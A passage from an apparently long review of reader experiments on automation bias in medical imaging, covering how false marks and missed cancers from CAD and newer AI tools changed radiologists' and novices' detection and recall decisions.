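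Kunar and colleagues' own experiments make it possible to separate the two. They taught groups of 24 non-radiologists to find masses that the researchers had pasted into real mammograms. Red boxes stood in for CAD marks. Of the films with a cancer, 60% had a box around it, 20% had a box somewhere else, and 20% had no box. About a quarter of the films without a mass also had a box. The cancer is unmarked both on films with a misplaced box and on cancer films with no box, so the only difference between them is the false mark.

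The table combines all five of their experiments. Different people took part with and without CAD.

| | One known cancer, on 2% of films | Eight possible masses, on 4% of films | Eight possible masses, on 50% of films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed without CAD | 10.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Cancers missed with CAD: box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Cancers missed with CAD: box elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% | 17.7% |
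| Cancers missed with CAD: no box | 25.8% | 16.3% | 14.6% |
| False reports without CAD | 0.2% | 13.1% | 10.8% |
| False reports with CAD: box | 2.8% | 47.0% | 11.3% |
| False reports with CAD: no box | 2.0% | 32.2% | 6.9% |

When participants had only one cancer to look for, CAD did the most harm when it marked nothing. Participants missed 25.8% of the cancers on films without a box, compared with 10.2% in the group that never had CAD. A false box elsewhere on the film reduced the misses to 14.8%.

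A likely reason is that a box was a useful hint about the whole film. About 6.4% of films with a box contained a cancer, compared with 0.5% of films without one. People also spent longer on healthy films that had a box (748 milliseconds, against 669 for those without), and the cancer was easy to recognise once they looked at it. A false mark can help people find what the machine missed if it makes them search the rest of the film.

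With eight possible masses, four cancerous and four benign, the effect reversed. On the sets where 4% of films had a mass, participants missed 24.4% of cancers when the box was somewhere else on the film and 16.3% when there was no box. They also reported a mass on 47% of the healthy films with a box. They no longer spent extra time on these films, so the box had probably drawn their attention without prompting a wider search. These results support two of the theoretical routes, accepting false flags and neglecting unmarked places.

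A change of threshold can't explain this, because misses and false reports both rose. The average rates imply a d' for cancers of about 1.4 on films without a box and 0.8 on films with a false box, compared with about 2.0 for the unaided group. When half of the films had a mass, the false box lowered d' less, from about 2.5 to 2.1.

The true harm may be larger, because participants only pressed a key to report that a mass was present and never had to point to it. Someone who mistook the tissue inside a false box for a mass would have received credit for finding the cancer elsewhere on the film.

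The same weakness affects another of their findings. In the experiment with rare masses, participants who reported a mass on a film with cancer correctly called it cancerous 74% of the time without a box, but 60% of the time with a misplaced one. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people assumed a mass outside the box must be benign, but some participants may have been judging the tissue inside it. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a 2023 paper from the same laboratory, reports that some of its experiments found this drop and others did not.

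The harm from CAD failing to box a cancer was less consistent. With eight possible masses and a mass on 4% of films, people using CAD missed slightly fewer of the unboxed cancers than the group without CAD (16.3% against 20.0%), but they were also much more willing to report a mass. When half of the films had a mass, people using CAD missed more of these cancers than the group without it (14.6% against 8.5%). Kunar and colleagues think people relied on the boxes because it is hard to keep so many kinds of mass in mind.

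### From students to professional reviewers

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence of cause, but the effects may differ in size for professional reviewers. Kunar and colleagues' participants typically spent one or two seconds on a film, and the box was there from the start. A radiologist using CAD as its designers intended would see the marks only after reading the film herself. The pasted masses were also obvious to anyone who looked at them, so the experiments mostly test whether people overlook a cancer. They are weaker evidence about cancers that a radiologist sees but judges to be benign. The FDA estimated that these made up half of missed cancers.

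Training may protect specialists from being misled by false alarms. Knocton and colleagues point out that novices more easily mistake a false alarm for a real target, while experienced sonar operators would quickly spot the machine's errors. Kunar and colleagues make a similar point about radiologists, but also cite studies in which experts were complacent about automation.

The stakes also matter. The students in the gauge experiment earned $9 an hour plus bonuses, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Kunar and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust the box to save effort when errors have minor consequences. Higher stakes could make a reviewer check more carefully, but they could also lower her threshold for reporting a problem, since she has more reason to fear missing one.

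The alarms in these experiments came without reasons. A student who heard a false alarm could check it against the gauge in a second or two. A programmer who receives a false but plausible account of a bug has to follow an argument before she can reject it, and the argument may persuade her. These experiments can't show how often that happens, or whether a written reason makes a false alarm easier to dismiss.

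## Experiments with mammogram readers and older CAD marks

Bin Zheng and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh ran the most direct test of whether false marks make professionals miss lesions. *Remote Patient Management in a Mammographic Screening Environment in Underserved Areas* (Gur, 2002) reprints the experiment, which *Radiology* published in 2001. Seven radiologists, all with at least three years' experience of mammograms, read 120 cases (209 images) on a screen. Thirty-five cases had no lesions. The rest showed 57 masses and 38 clusters of calcifications, some malignant and some benign, which the researchers had chosen because they were hard to see.

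Each radiologist read every case five times, with an average of 48 days between readings. One reading had no marks. In the other four, the computer marked either 90% or 50% of the lesions and made either 0.5 or 2.0 false marks per image. Testing every combination let the researchers vary the false alarms while keeping the share of lesions marked the same. The lower false-mark rate is close to that of the commercial program ImageChecker, which put about two marks on a case of four images.

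The radiologists had to point to each suspicious place and rate how sure they were. Zheng and colleagues compared how many lesions the radiologists found at the same number of false reports per image, so a worse result means they were worse at telling lesions from other tissue, not just more reluctant to report them. Pointing also prevented a radiologist from getting credit for a lesion when she had reported a false mark instead, which could happen in Kunar and colleagues' experiments.

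The radiologists did better with marks than without them when the computer marked 90% of lesions and made 0.5 false marks per image. When false marks became more common, they got worse at finding masses. Their detection of calcifications depended more on how many lesions the computer marked. They found about 60% of the calcification clusters without marks or when the computer marked half of them, and about 75% when it marked 90%. The results for masses and calcifications may differ partly because most of the false marks were for masses. At the higher false-mark rate, there were 1.55 false mass marks and 0.45 false calcification marks per image.

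The next table gives averages per radiologist. The precision figures follow from the numbers of true and false marks at each setting.

| Lesions marked, false marks per image | Precision of the marks | Marked lesions missed, but found without CAD | Unmarked lesions missed | Unmarked lesions missed, but found without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 0.5 | 45% | 3.9 of 85 | 5.7 of 10 | 0.4 |
| 90%, 2.0 | 17% | 4.3 of 85 | 5.7 of 10 | 0.4 |
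| 50%, 0.5 | 31% | 4.6 of 48 | 14.4 of 47 | 3.0 |
| 50%, 2.0 | 10% | 4.9 of 48 | 18.0 of 47 | 5.7 |

The higher rate of false alarms hardly increased how often the radiologists dismissed the machine's true marks. At either sensitivity, the number of marked lesions that they missed with CAD but had found without it rose by less than half a lesion. If false alarms had taught them to ignore the machine, this number should have risen more.

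The harm appeared among lesions the computer had not marked. When the computer marked half of the lesions, the extra false marks raised the number of unmarked lesions missed from 14.4 to 18.0. All seven radiologists missed more, but the increase was not statistically significant (P = .16). The number of unmarked lesions they had found without CAD but missed with it rose significantly, from 3.0 to 5.7 (P = .03). When the computer marked 90% of the lesions, the extra false marks made no difference, but with only ten unmarked lesions, a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

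The agreement among the seven radiologists is weaker evidence than it looks. A program picked the marked lesions at random for each setting, so the 47 unmarked ones probably differed between the two false-mark rates. If the unmarked lesions were harder to find at the higher rate, all seven would have missed more. Counting only lesions that the same radiologist had found without CAD reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even so, the results fit the cry-wolf effect less well than the theory that false marks take attention away from the rest of the image.

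As in Kunar and colleagues' experiments, the marks were visible from the start, which probably made distraction more likely than in a clinic. The radiologists also had less reason to distrust the marks, because even at the worst setting one mark in ten was right, far more than in screening, and the setting changed every 30 cases. Zheng and colleagues think these changes made the effects smaller.

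False marks did not affect how the radiologists judged lesions they had already found. The radiologists' AUC for distinguishing malignant from benign lesions was between 0.68 and 0.70 in all five readings. In some of Kunar and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a misplaced box seemed to make novices less willing to call a mass cancerous.

### Cancers without a correct mark

Alberdi and colleagues (2004) designed their experiment to study CAD's misses. Twenty British readers, who had all used CAD in an earlier trial, read the 60 cases with its marks. The software had failed to mark 20 of the 30 cancers correctly, and the readers found only 52% of the cancers. To find out whether the cases were just difficult, the researchers then had another 19 readers read them without CAD. This group found 68%.

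| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD | Extra reluctance to recall with CAD (difference in z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% | 0.34 |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% | 0.71 |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% | 0.28 |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% | 0.38 |

The last column converts the percentages into positions on the bell curve so that the rows can be compared. In every row, the readers with CAD were more reluctant to recall women, even when the software had marked the cancer correctly. The researchers had not assigned readers to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in strictness regardless of CAD. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, and most of the others were radiographers trained to read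 mammograms.

But a general difference in strictness should shift every row by a similar amount. Four rows shift by 0.3 to 0.4, while the unmarked cancers shift by 0.7, which suggests that the absence of marks had its own effect. Cancers with marks only in the wrong places shifted no more than correctly marked ones, so there is no sign that false marks did additional harm.

Some of the unmarked cancers may have been impossible to see. Six experienced readers looked at all 30 again after learning where each cancer was, and the researchers concluded from their answers that six were probably undetectable on a mammogram. Without those six, the readers with CAD found 61% of the cancers and those without it found 73%, still a significant difference. For unmarked cancers, the figures became 33% and 54%, and the shift fell from 0.7 to 0.5.

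The totals for all 60 cases help to separate the readers' threshold from their discrimination. Readers with CAD found 52% of the cancers and correctly passed 90% of the healthy women, compared with 68% and 86% for readers without it. This gives a discrimination (d') of 1.33 with CAD and 1.55 without it, and a threshold (c) of 0.62 with CAD and 0.31 without it. The stricter threshold accounts for about half of the difference in cancers found. With a d' of 1.55 and the same 10% of healthy women wrongly recalled, the readers with CAD would have found about 60% of the cancers.

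This split is only rough, because the difference in specificity was not statistically significant and the rates in the table imply higher specificities than the totals do, about 93% with CAD and 88% without it. With those figures, d' is 1.54 with CAD and 1.62 without it, and the stricter threshold accounts for most of the drop in sensitivity.

The experiment can't show what would have happened with more or fewer false alarms. Alberdi and colleagues meant to keep them as common as in the earlier trial, but their table of cases shows no marks on 18 of the 30 healthy cases (60%), while their text gives 27%. Ten of the 20 readers later answered a questionnaire. Five of them found the marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer were distracting. Four thought that CAD had missed the same share of cancers as before, although the share had about doubled. The readers may therefore have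 relied on the absence of marks because they hadn't noticed that CAD had become less reliable.

Stephen Taplin and colleagues avoided the problem of unmatched groups by having the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without CAD, in sessions six months apart. According to Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*, a news report on the experiment, CAD had no overall effect on sensitivity. The radiologists found 63.2% of the cancers diagnosed within a year when they read without CAD and 62% when they read with it. For cancers that CAD had marked, the figures were 82.7% and 83.1%. But for visible cancers that CAD had left unmarked, the figure fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it, a relative drop of about a fifth.

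The radiologists were also slightly better at correctly clearing healthy women when they used CAD. This fits better with their being reassured by the absence of CAD marks than with their having too little time to check unmarked areas.

### A trial with no average effect

The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' CAD group had taken part in one of the largest reader experiments on CAD, which Paul Taylor and colleagues at University College London published in 2004. Fifty readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with ImageChecker's marks and once without. The order was random, and at least a week passed between readings. The marks had no significant effect on sensitivity or specificity.

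In *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) grouped the readers' decisions by what the software had marked.

| Type of case | Wrong decisions without CAD | Wrong decisions with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 14.0% | 12.4% |
| Cancer, not correctly marked | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Healthy, marked | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| Healthy, no marks | 15.5% | 9.7% |

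False marks made little difference to how often readers recalled healthy women. With CAD, readers wrongly recalled 1.1 percentage points more of the healthy women whose mammograms had false marks, but the increase was not significant. Their decisions about these women often differed between the two readings, in both directions. In 495 pairs of readings they were right only without CAD, and in 443 they were right only with it. Most of these changes were probably due to ordinary inconsistency.

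The only significant change in the table is for healthy women whose films had no marks, among whom CAD reduced wrong recalls by more than a third. Researchers who watched the readers at work saw some of them treat the absence of a mark as evidence against recalling a woman. This helped here because the women were healthy, but the same response leads readers not to recall women with unmarked cancers.

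The readers also made little use of the correct marks. Without CAD, they made 741 wrong decisions about cancers, and the software had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of these. If they had acted on every correct mark and still identified every cancer they had found without CAD, their sensitivity would have risen by 10.5 percentage points, but it rose by half a point. Readers dismissed many marks, including some correct ones, as harmless features or flaws in the image. They also came to expect marks on certain features, and sometimes dismissed a mark because they had already judged the feature to be benign.

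Every reader saw marks from the same software, so the trial can't show whether the many false alarms caused this or whether more precise marks would have persuaded readers more often. AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored?* describes a partial test from a later British screening trial, an analysis of 16 correctly marked cancers that readers had not recalled. If an excess of marks had led readers to dismiss the true ones, these films should have had more marks than others. The researchers found no relation between dismissing a correct mark and the number or size of the marks, though 16 cancers are too few to rule one out.

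### Do false marks cause needless recalls?

Gilbert and colleagues found a clear association between marks and recall decisions in a sample closer to ordinary screening. Their readers judged the films before looking at the marks, and the decisions did not affect the women's care. Of the 861 healthy women in the analysis, the readers chose to recall 7% of those with at least one mark and 2% of those with none.

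This doesn't show that the marks caused the extra recalls. The software looks for features that also worry people, and the analysis had no readings of the same films without CAD. The University College London trial did, and without CAD its readers wrongly recalled 18.9% of the healthy women whose films the software would mark and 15.5% of the others, a gap of 3.4 points. With CAD the gap was 10.3 points, and more than four-fifths of the increase came from fewer recalls of women without marks. Needless recalls can therefore be more common among marked films mainly because the absence of marks leads readers to recall fewer of the other women.

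In Gilbert and colleagues' sample, readers also recalled healthy women more often when the software's marks were larger, which reflected stronger evidence. Readers recalled 10% of the healthy women with a large mass mark and 5% of those with only a small one. For calcifications, they recalled five of the 11 women with a large mark and two of the 72 with a small one. All of these women had marks, so reassurance from an absence of marks can't explain the difference. The readers may have taken a large mark as a stronger warning, or the features that led the software to place a large mark may also have looked suspicious to them.

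The same relation held for cancers that showed up as masses. Readers recalled 94% of those with a large, correctly placed mark and 71% of those with a small one. If readers respond to the size of a mark, they could find it easier to tell true warnings from false ones, because the software is more often right when its evidence is strong. But a large false mark would then do more harm than a small one.

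### Individual places on the films

Recalling a woman with cancer counts as correct even if the reader was worried about the wrong part of the breast. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, therefore went back to the paper forms from the University College London trial, on which readers had marked the areas that concerned them. They entered 2,889 reports on 59 cancers into a database and analysed the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall.

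Readers were 12.3 percentage points more likely to note a place on the form, and 4.9 points more likely to rate it as suspicious, when they could see a false mark there than when they read the same films without marks. A correct mark on a cancer raised both figures by only 2.8 points. When a cancer had no correct mark, readers were 3.7 points less likely to rate it as suspicious with CAD than without it.

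This extra suspicion did not lead to more recalls for the wrong reason. Readers recalled a woman with cancer because of some other place on her films 196 times without CAD and 196 times with it. These made up about one in seven recalls of women with these cancers. In the clinic, such a recall might still lead doctors to the cancer, but they would examine the wrong place first.

The effect of CAD also differed between cancers, which the average does not show. In their 2005 paper, Alberdi and colleagues compared how many readers missed each cancer with and without the marks. Cancers that fewer than 60% of readers missed without CAD tended to become easier to detect with it, while those that more than 60% missed tended to become harder. Chance alone would produce the opposite pattern, because when unusually many readers miss a cancer the first time, fewer will usually miss it the second time.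 A likelier reason is that the software also failed to mark many of the difficult cancers, and readers took the absence of marks as reassurance.

Differences between readers suggest another possible effect of false alarms. An earlier reanalysis of the trial, led by Andrey Povyakalo, suggested that CAD helped weaker readers find the easier cancers and made the best readers miss more of the difficult ones. In the 2008 analysis, Alberdi and colleagues looked only at places where CAD had correctly marked a cancer. A correct mark reduced the chance of error on moderately difficult cancers for more than two-thirds of the readers, those weaker at telling cancers from healthy cases. For the best 10–20%, it increased the chance of error on cancers that about half of the readers misjudged.

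It is surprising that a correct mark would make a good reader less likely to suspect a cancer. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that marks may distract the best readers, or that these readers may see so many false marks that they unintentionally learn to treat a mark on a slightly suspicious place as a reason to worry less. The evidence is thin because it comes from an exploratory analysis, and the best 10–20% of the readers were only five to ten people.

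## Experiments with wrong suggestions from current medical AI

The older CAD programs put plain marks on a film. Many newer systems also give each marked region a suspicion score or suggest a verdict on the whole case. This changes the meaning of a false alarm, because a reader could take a score of 20 out of 100 as a sign that there is probably nothing to worry about, even though the region was flagged.

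### Misses and false alarms with the same ten readers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they judged the same mammograms with a commercial AI system made by Lunit, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. Eye trackers recorded where they looked.

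The researchers chose cases on which the AI was often wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms about 14 of the 20 healthy women. Among the cancers the AI had missed, the median reader found 71% without AI and 39% with it. Among the healthy women with false alarms, the median reader correctly passed 21% without AI and 39% with it. These experienced readers therefore became less likely to recall healthy women whom the AI had flagged, whereas accepting the false flags would have made them more likely to do so.

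AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these women. The AI put three marks on her films, two with a score of 35 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious when they read her films without AI, but only two did with AI.

Everyone read without AI first, so the effect of the AI is mixed up with anything else that changed between the two rounds. The readers wrongly recalled about 11 of the 14 healthy women in the first round and may have been more reluctant to recall women in the second. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. On the z scale used earlier for Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, readers became more reluctant to recall by about 0.5 for the healthy women and 0.8 for the missed cancers. A general shift of 0.5 could therefore account for the whole gain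 in specificity and more than half of the loss in sensitivity. This calculation is rough because it uses medians. A group that read the films twice without AI would have been a useful comparison.

The case mix also matters, because the AI was slightly worse than chance at identifying which women in this set had cancer. It had correctly marked 65% of the cancers but raised false alarms about 70% of the healthy women. Readers who trusted it as much as it deserves in ordinary screening would do badly on this set. The fall from 71% to 39% is good evidence that readers can miss more cancers when the AI misses them, but it doesn't show how many cancers a clinic would miss. With only 14 films of cancers the AI missed, a few unusual ones could also have changed the result considerably.

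Reading took a median of 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. That is at most about two extra seconds per mark, less than the three to seven seconds that Mayo and colleagues cite for older CAD. Some of the marks were correct, and films with many marks may take longer to read regardless, so false alarms alone do not explain the nine-second difference.

### Less searching with AI

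News reports disagree about the eye-tracking results. In Taib and colleagues' abstract, when the AI missed a cancer, readers made fewer fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) with it than without it, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. On cases with false alarms, their fixations were shorter, 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers instead. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, agrees with the abstract and quotes the researchers' view that readers gave false marks a "quicker, more superficial review". He also quotes their finding that fixations did not change when the AI was right.

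These differences are small. A 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems unlikely to explain why readers found little more than half as many of the cancers the AI missed, unless the drop was much larger around those cancers. Some readers probably looked at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

Radiologists can search less of an image with AI and still read it more accurately. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. With AI, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, but they looked at the cancers for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. Their AUC, which measures how well they distinguished mammograms with cancer from those without, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Total reading time hardly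 changed.

The AI gave each region a score from 1 to 100. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers suggests that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and that high scores prompted a second, more careful look. Both responses help when the scores are accurate. The averages don't show how radiologists did on the films where the AI was wrong, so a larger gain on the other films could hide worse results on the few cancers the AI missed.

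The radiologist Filippo Pesapane discusses a similar contrast in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. A week after Taib and colleagues' paper appeared in *Radiology*, the same journal published a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. Pesapane argues that the human reader, rather than the algorithm, explains why one study found harm and the other a benefit. But the two results also cover different cases. Taib and colleagues' figure of 39% is only for cancers that the AI missed, while a detection rate also includes those it found, so the same reader could produce both results.

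### Verdicts without a score

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) found that false alarms misled radiologists. Participants read 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They read the set once without AI and then three times with what they believed were different AI programs. The researchers had actually chosen the verdicts. The word "Normal" or "Abnormal" appeared in the corner of each image, and the experimenter read it aloud. The verdict was wrong for 12 patients, eight with false alarms and four with missed cancers.

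For the eight patients for whom the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists wrongly asked for a scan 51% of the time without AI and 80–86% with it. For the four whose cancers the AI missed, they failed to ask for a scan 3% of the time without AI and 21–33% with it. The ranges cover three versions of the experiment, which differed in whether the AI put a box around the suspicious area and whether the radiologists believed its result would stay in the patient's file.

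The session without AI always came first here too, but a change in strictness can't explain the result. Stricter radiologists would have ordered fewer scans for everyone, but these followed the AI's verdicts, ordering more scans after a false alarm and fewer after a miss. The evidence is still thin, because the researchers analysed only five radiologists (they left out a sixth, who had doubted the cover story), and four missed cancers gave them only 20 decisions in each session.

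Readers may move their own suspicion towards the AI's, which could explain both experiments. Suppose a reader recalls patients when her suspicion is above 50 out of 100. She would give a healthy woman's mammogram 60, but the AI has marked it with a score of 35. If she moves halfway towards the AI's score, she ends up at 47.5 and doesn't recall the woman. The mark counts as a false alarm in the researchers' table, even though it lowered her suspicion. Now suppose she would give a healthy patient's X-ray 40, but the screen shows "Abnormal", which she treats as a 90. Moving halfway takes her to 65, so she orders a scan that she wouldn't have ordered alone.

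Both groups of false alarms fit this account. Taib and colleagues' readers were already highly suspicious of the healthy women, and at least some of the marks had low scores. Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists were undecided about their healthy cases, and the AI's verdict came without a score that might have weakened it. If the account is right, false alarms with high scores should lead to more needless recalls and those with low scores to fewer. Gilbert and colleagues found that readers recalled more healthy women with large CAD marks, which is consistent with this, although those films may also have looked more suspicious. A better test would be an experiment like Taib and colleagues' that reported results separately for high-scoring and low-scoring false marks.

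This contrast does not appear when the AI misses a cancer. An unmarked cancer and the word "Normal" both make a reader less suspicious, and detection fell in both experiments.

### How much experience protects

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied false alarms about aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain that can burst. Nine radiologists each read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, using a commercial AI program for half of the scans in the first session and for the other half in the second. Practice is therefore less likely to explain the results than in Taib and colleagues' experiment. The program marked at least one false finding in half of the scans, usually a harmless loop or widening of a blood vessel.

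The readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The next table shows how the three groups rated the AI's false findings and how many of the real aneurysms they found. Each group had three readers, who together gave 30 ratings of the false findings.

| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| False findings rated 1, without AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
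| False findings rated 1, with AI | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |
| Follow-up MRI scans recommended for them, without AI | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Follow-up MRI scans recommended for them, with AI | 21 | 9 | 6 |
| Real aneurysms found, without AI | 69% | 97% | 94% |
| Real aneurysms found, with AI | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The inexperienced readers were residents with six to 12 months in neuroradiology. False AI findings made them much more suspicious, mostly of places that readers had confidently rated as normal without AI. The very experienced readers, all certified neuroradiologists, did not change their ratings significantly. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, and experience may not remove that pressure.

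The residents, who accepted the most false findings, also gained the most from correct ones. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant, while their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%. Lowering their threshold enough to cause that drop in specificity would have raised their sensitivity to only about 83%, so the AI also made them better at telling aneurysms from normal vessels. But the researchers had encouraged trust in the AI by showing everyone five correct findings beforehand, and the test included no aneurysm that the AI had missed, so the readers never missed one by trusting the AI when it flagged nothing. Many said they weren't worried about such misses because they assumed the makers had tuned the program for high sensitivity.

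The experiment is good evidence that false alarms make inexperienced readers report aneurysms that aren't there. It can't show whether false alarms distract readers from real aneurysms, because the scans with correctly marked aneurysms had no false marks.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found that experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how likely a finding is to be cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at all three experience levels chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists chose correctly 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced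 ones 45.5%.

Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of this drop the wrong suggestions caused. Some of those 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway. The comparison between groups is more useful, because all the groups saw the same cases. For suggestions that were too high, which work like false alarms, Dratsch and colleagues scored bias towards the suggestion at 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Their evidence that experience protects is therefore clearest for false alarms, and it doesn't establish the same protection against suggestions that are too low.

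Confidence may explain part of the difference. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists, who had read mammograms for an average of five months, rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. A run of correct suggestions at the start may have contributed to these ratings. People seem to respond differently when they see a machine fail often. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave 94 radiographers and students advice from an AI that was right about only 12 of 21 bone X-ray examinations, and the participants' trust in it fell during the study.

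A team led by Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested smaller errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the team secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category, then had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it after making a first judgement, they changed a correct judgement to match it in 61 of 180 cases (34%).

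The second figure is stronger evidence that the advice caused the errors, because the radiologists had already been right. It also counts against the rule that readers should look at the films before they see the marks, since doing so barely reduced the number of wrong decisions. However, because these rates combine wrong advice in both directions, they can't show whether false alarms or false reassurance did more harm. A change of one category also doesn't always affect whether a woman gets more tests.

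Experience made a modest difference in Milan. The least experienced readers followed 42% of the wrong recommendations that they saw first, compared with 30% for the most experienced, but each group had only two radiologists. When the researchers added a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, the overall rate fell from 36% to 18%. The heatmaps always came in the last round, after the radiologists had read every mammogram twice, so familiarity with the cases may have contributed to the improvement.

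Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, did separate the two directions. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, half of the residents saw a correct estimate and the other half saw a wrong one. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and ten were in later years and had completed a breast radiology rotation.

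| Correct decisions about what to do next | Early residents | Advanced residents |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correct estimate | 92% | 88% |
| Cancer, estimate too low | 48% | 96% |
| Benign, estimate too high | 48% | 92% |

With a correct estimate, the early residents made the right decision in 76% of the benign cases. Estimates that were too high lowered their accuracy by 28 percentage points, and estimates that were too low lowered it by 44. The advanced residents resisted both kinds of wrong estimate. Each percentage is based on 25 decisions, so the difference between 88% and 96% is only two decisions.

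Surprisingly, residents near the end of their training resisted false reassurance better than the readers in Taib and colleagues' study, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The tasks may explain why. The written cases already described the abnormality, so a resident only had to judge how serious it was, whereas a mammogram reader must first notice the cancer. Experience may make people better at rejecting a bad interpretation of something in front of them without making them search equally hard when a machine has marked nothing. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, noted that experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study handled the false marks well but not the missed cancers.

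### Second readers who overrule the AI

Screening programmes often have two radiologists read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) simulated this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reading came from either a commercial AI or one of five radiologists. One of four other radiologists then saw the first reader's boxes on the mammograms and could accept them, dismiss them or add new ones. The researchers decided at random whether the AI or a human read first, and whether the second reader knew which. The boxes looked the same whether they came from the AI or a radiologist.

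After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI as when it came from a human. Most of this difference arose because second readers overturned the AI's false alarms more readily than those raised by humans. The next table combines AI and human first readings and counts each breast separately.

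| First reading | Second reader right | Second reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 193 | 201 |
| Missed cancer | 20 | 32 |
| Correctly marked cancer | 303 | 13 |
| Correctly unmarked healthy breast | 943 | 55 |

Second readers corrected 49% of the false alarms and 38% of the missed cancers. They rarely missed a cancer that had already been pointed out (13 times in 316), and Sossavi and colleagues report that the AI had made the first reading in all 13 cases.

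On the first reading, the AI and the radiologists found almost the same share of cancers, 83.6% and 84.3%. After the second reading, sensitivity was 85.2% when the AI had gone first and 90.7% when a human had. About 184 of the decisions about breasts with cancer followed an AI reading, so the 13 dismissals of correct AI marks lowered sensitivity for those decisions by about seven percentage points, more than the full 5.5-point difference.

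This looks like the cry-wolf effect. The AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists (specificity of 71.5%, compared with 84.5%), and second readers rejected some of its correct warnings along with the wrong ones. But the researchers did not vary the AI's false alarm rate, so they can't rule out that the dismissed cancers just looked harmless, or that the second readers would have been as sceptical of a more precise AI.

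The extra scrutiny also did not remove all the additional false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues estimated that, with cancer in 0.6% of cases, the process would recall 208 of every 1,000 cases when the AI read first and 168 when a radiologist did. Second readers can be better at correcting an AI's mistakes than a radiologist's and still leave more uncorrected, because there are more to correct.

Distrust of machines may not be the main reason second readers overturned more of the AI's false alarms. Second readers corrected 19.1% of errors when they were told who had made the first reading and 13.6% when they were not, so the source had some influence. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

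The AI's false alarms may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers dismissed 63% of its false marks on large benign calcifications, 46% of those on small ones, and only 21% of those on benign masses. A radiologist might seldom mark large benign calcifications.

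## Records from clinics and randomised screening trials

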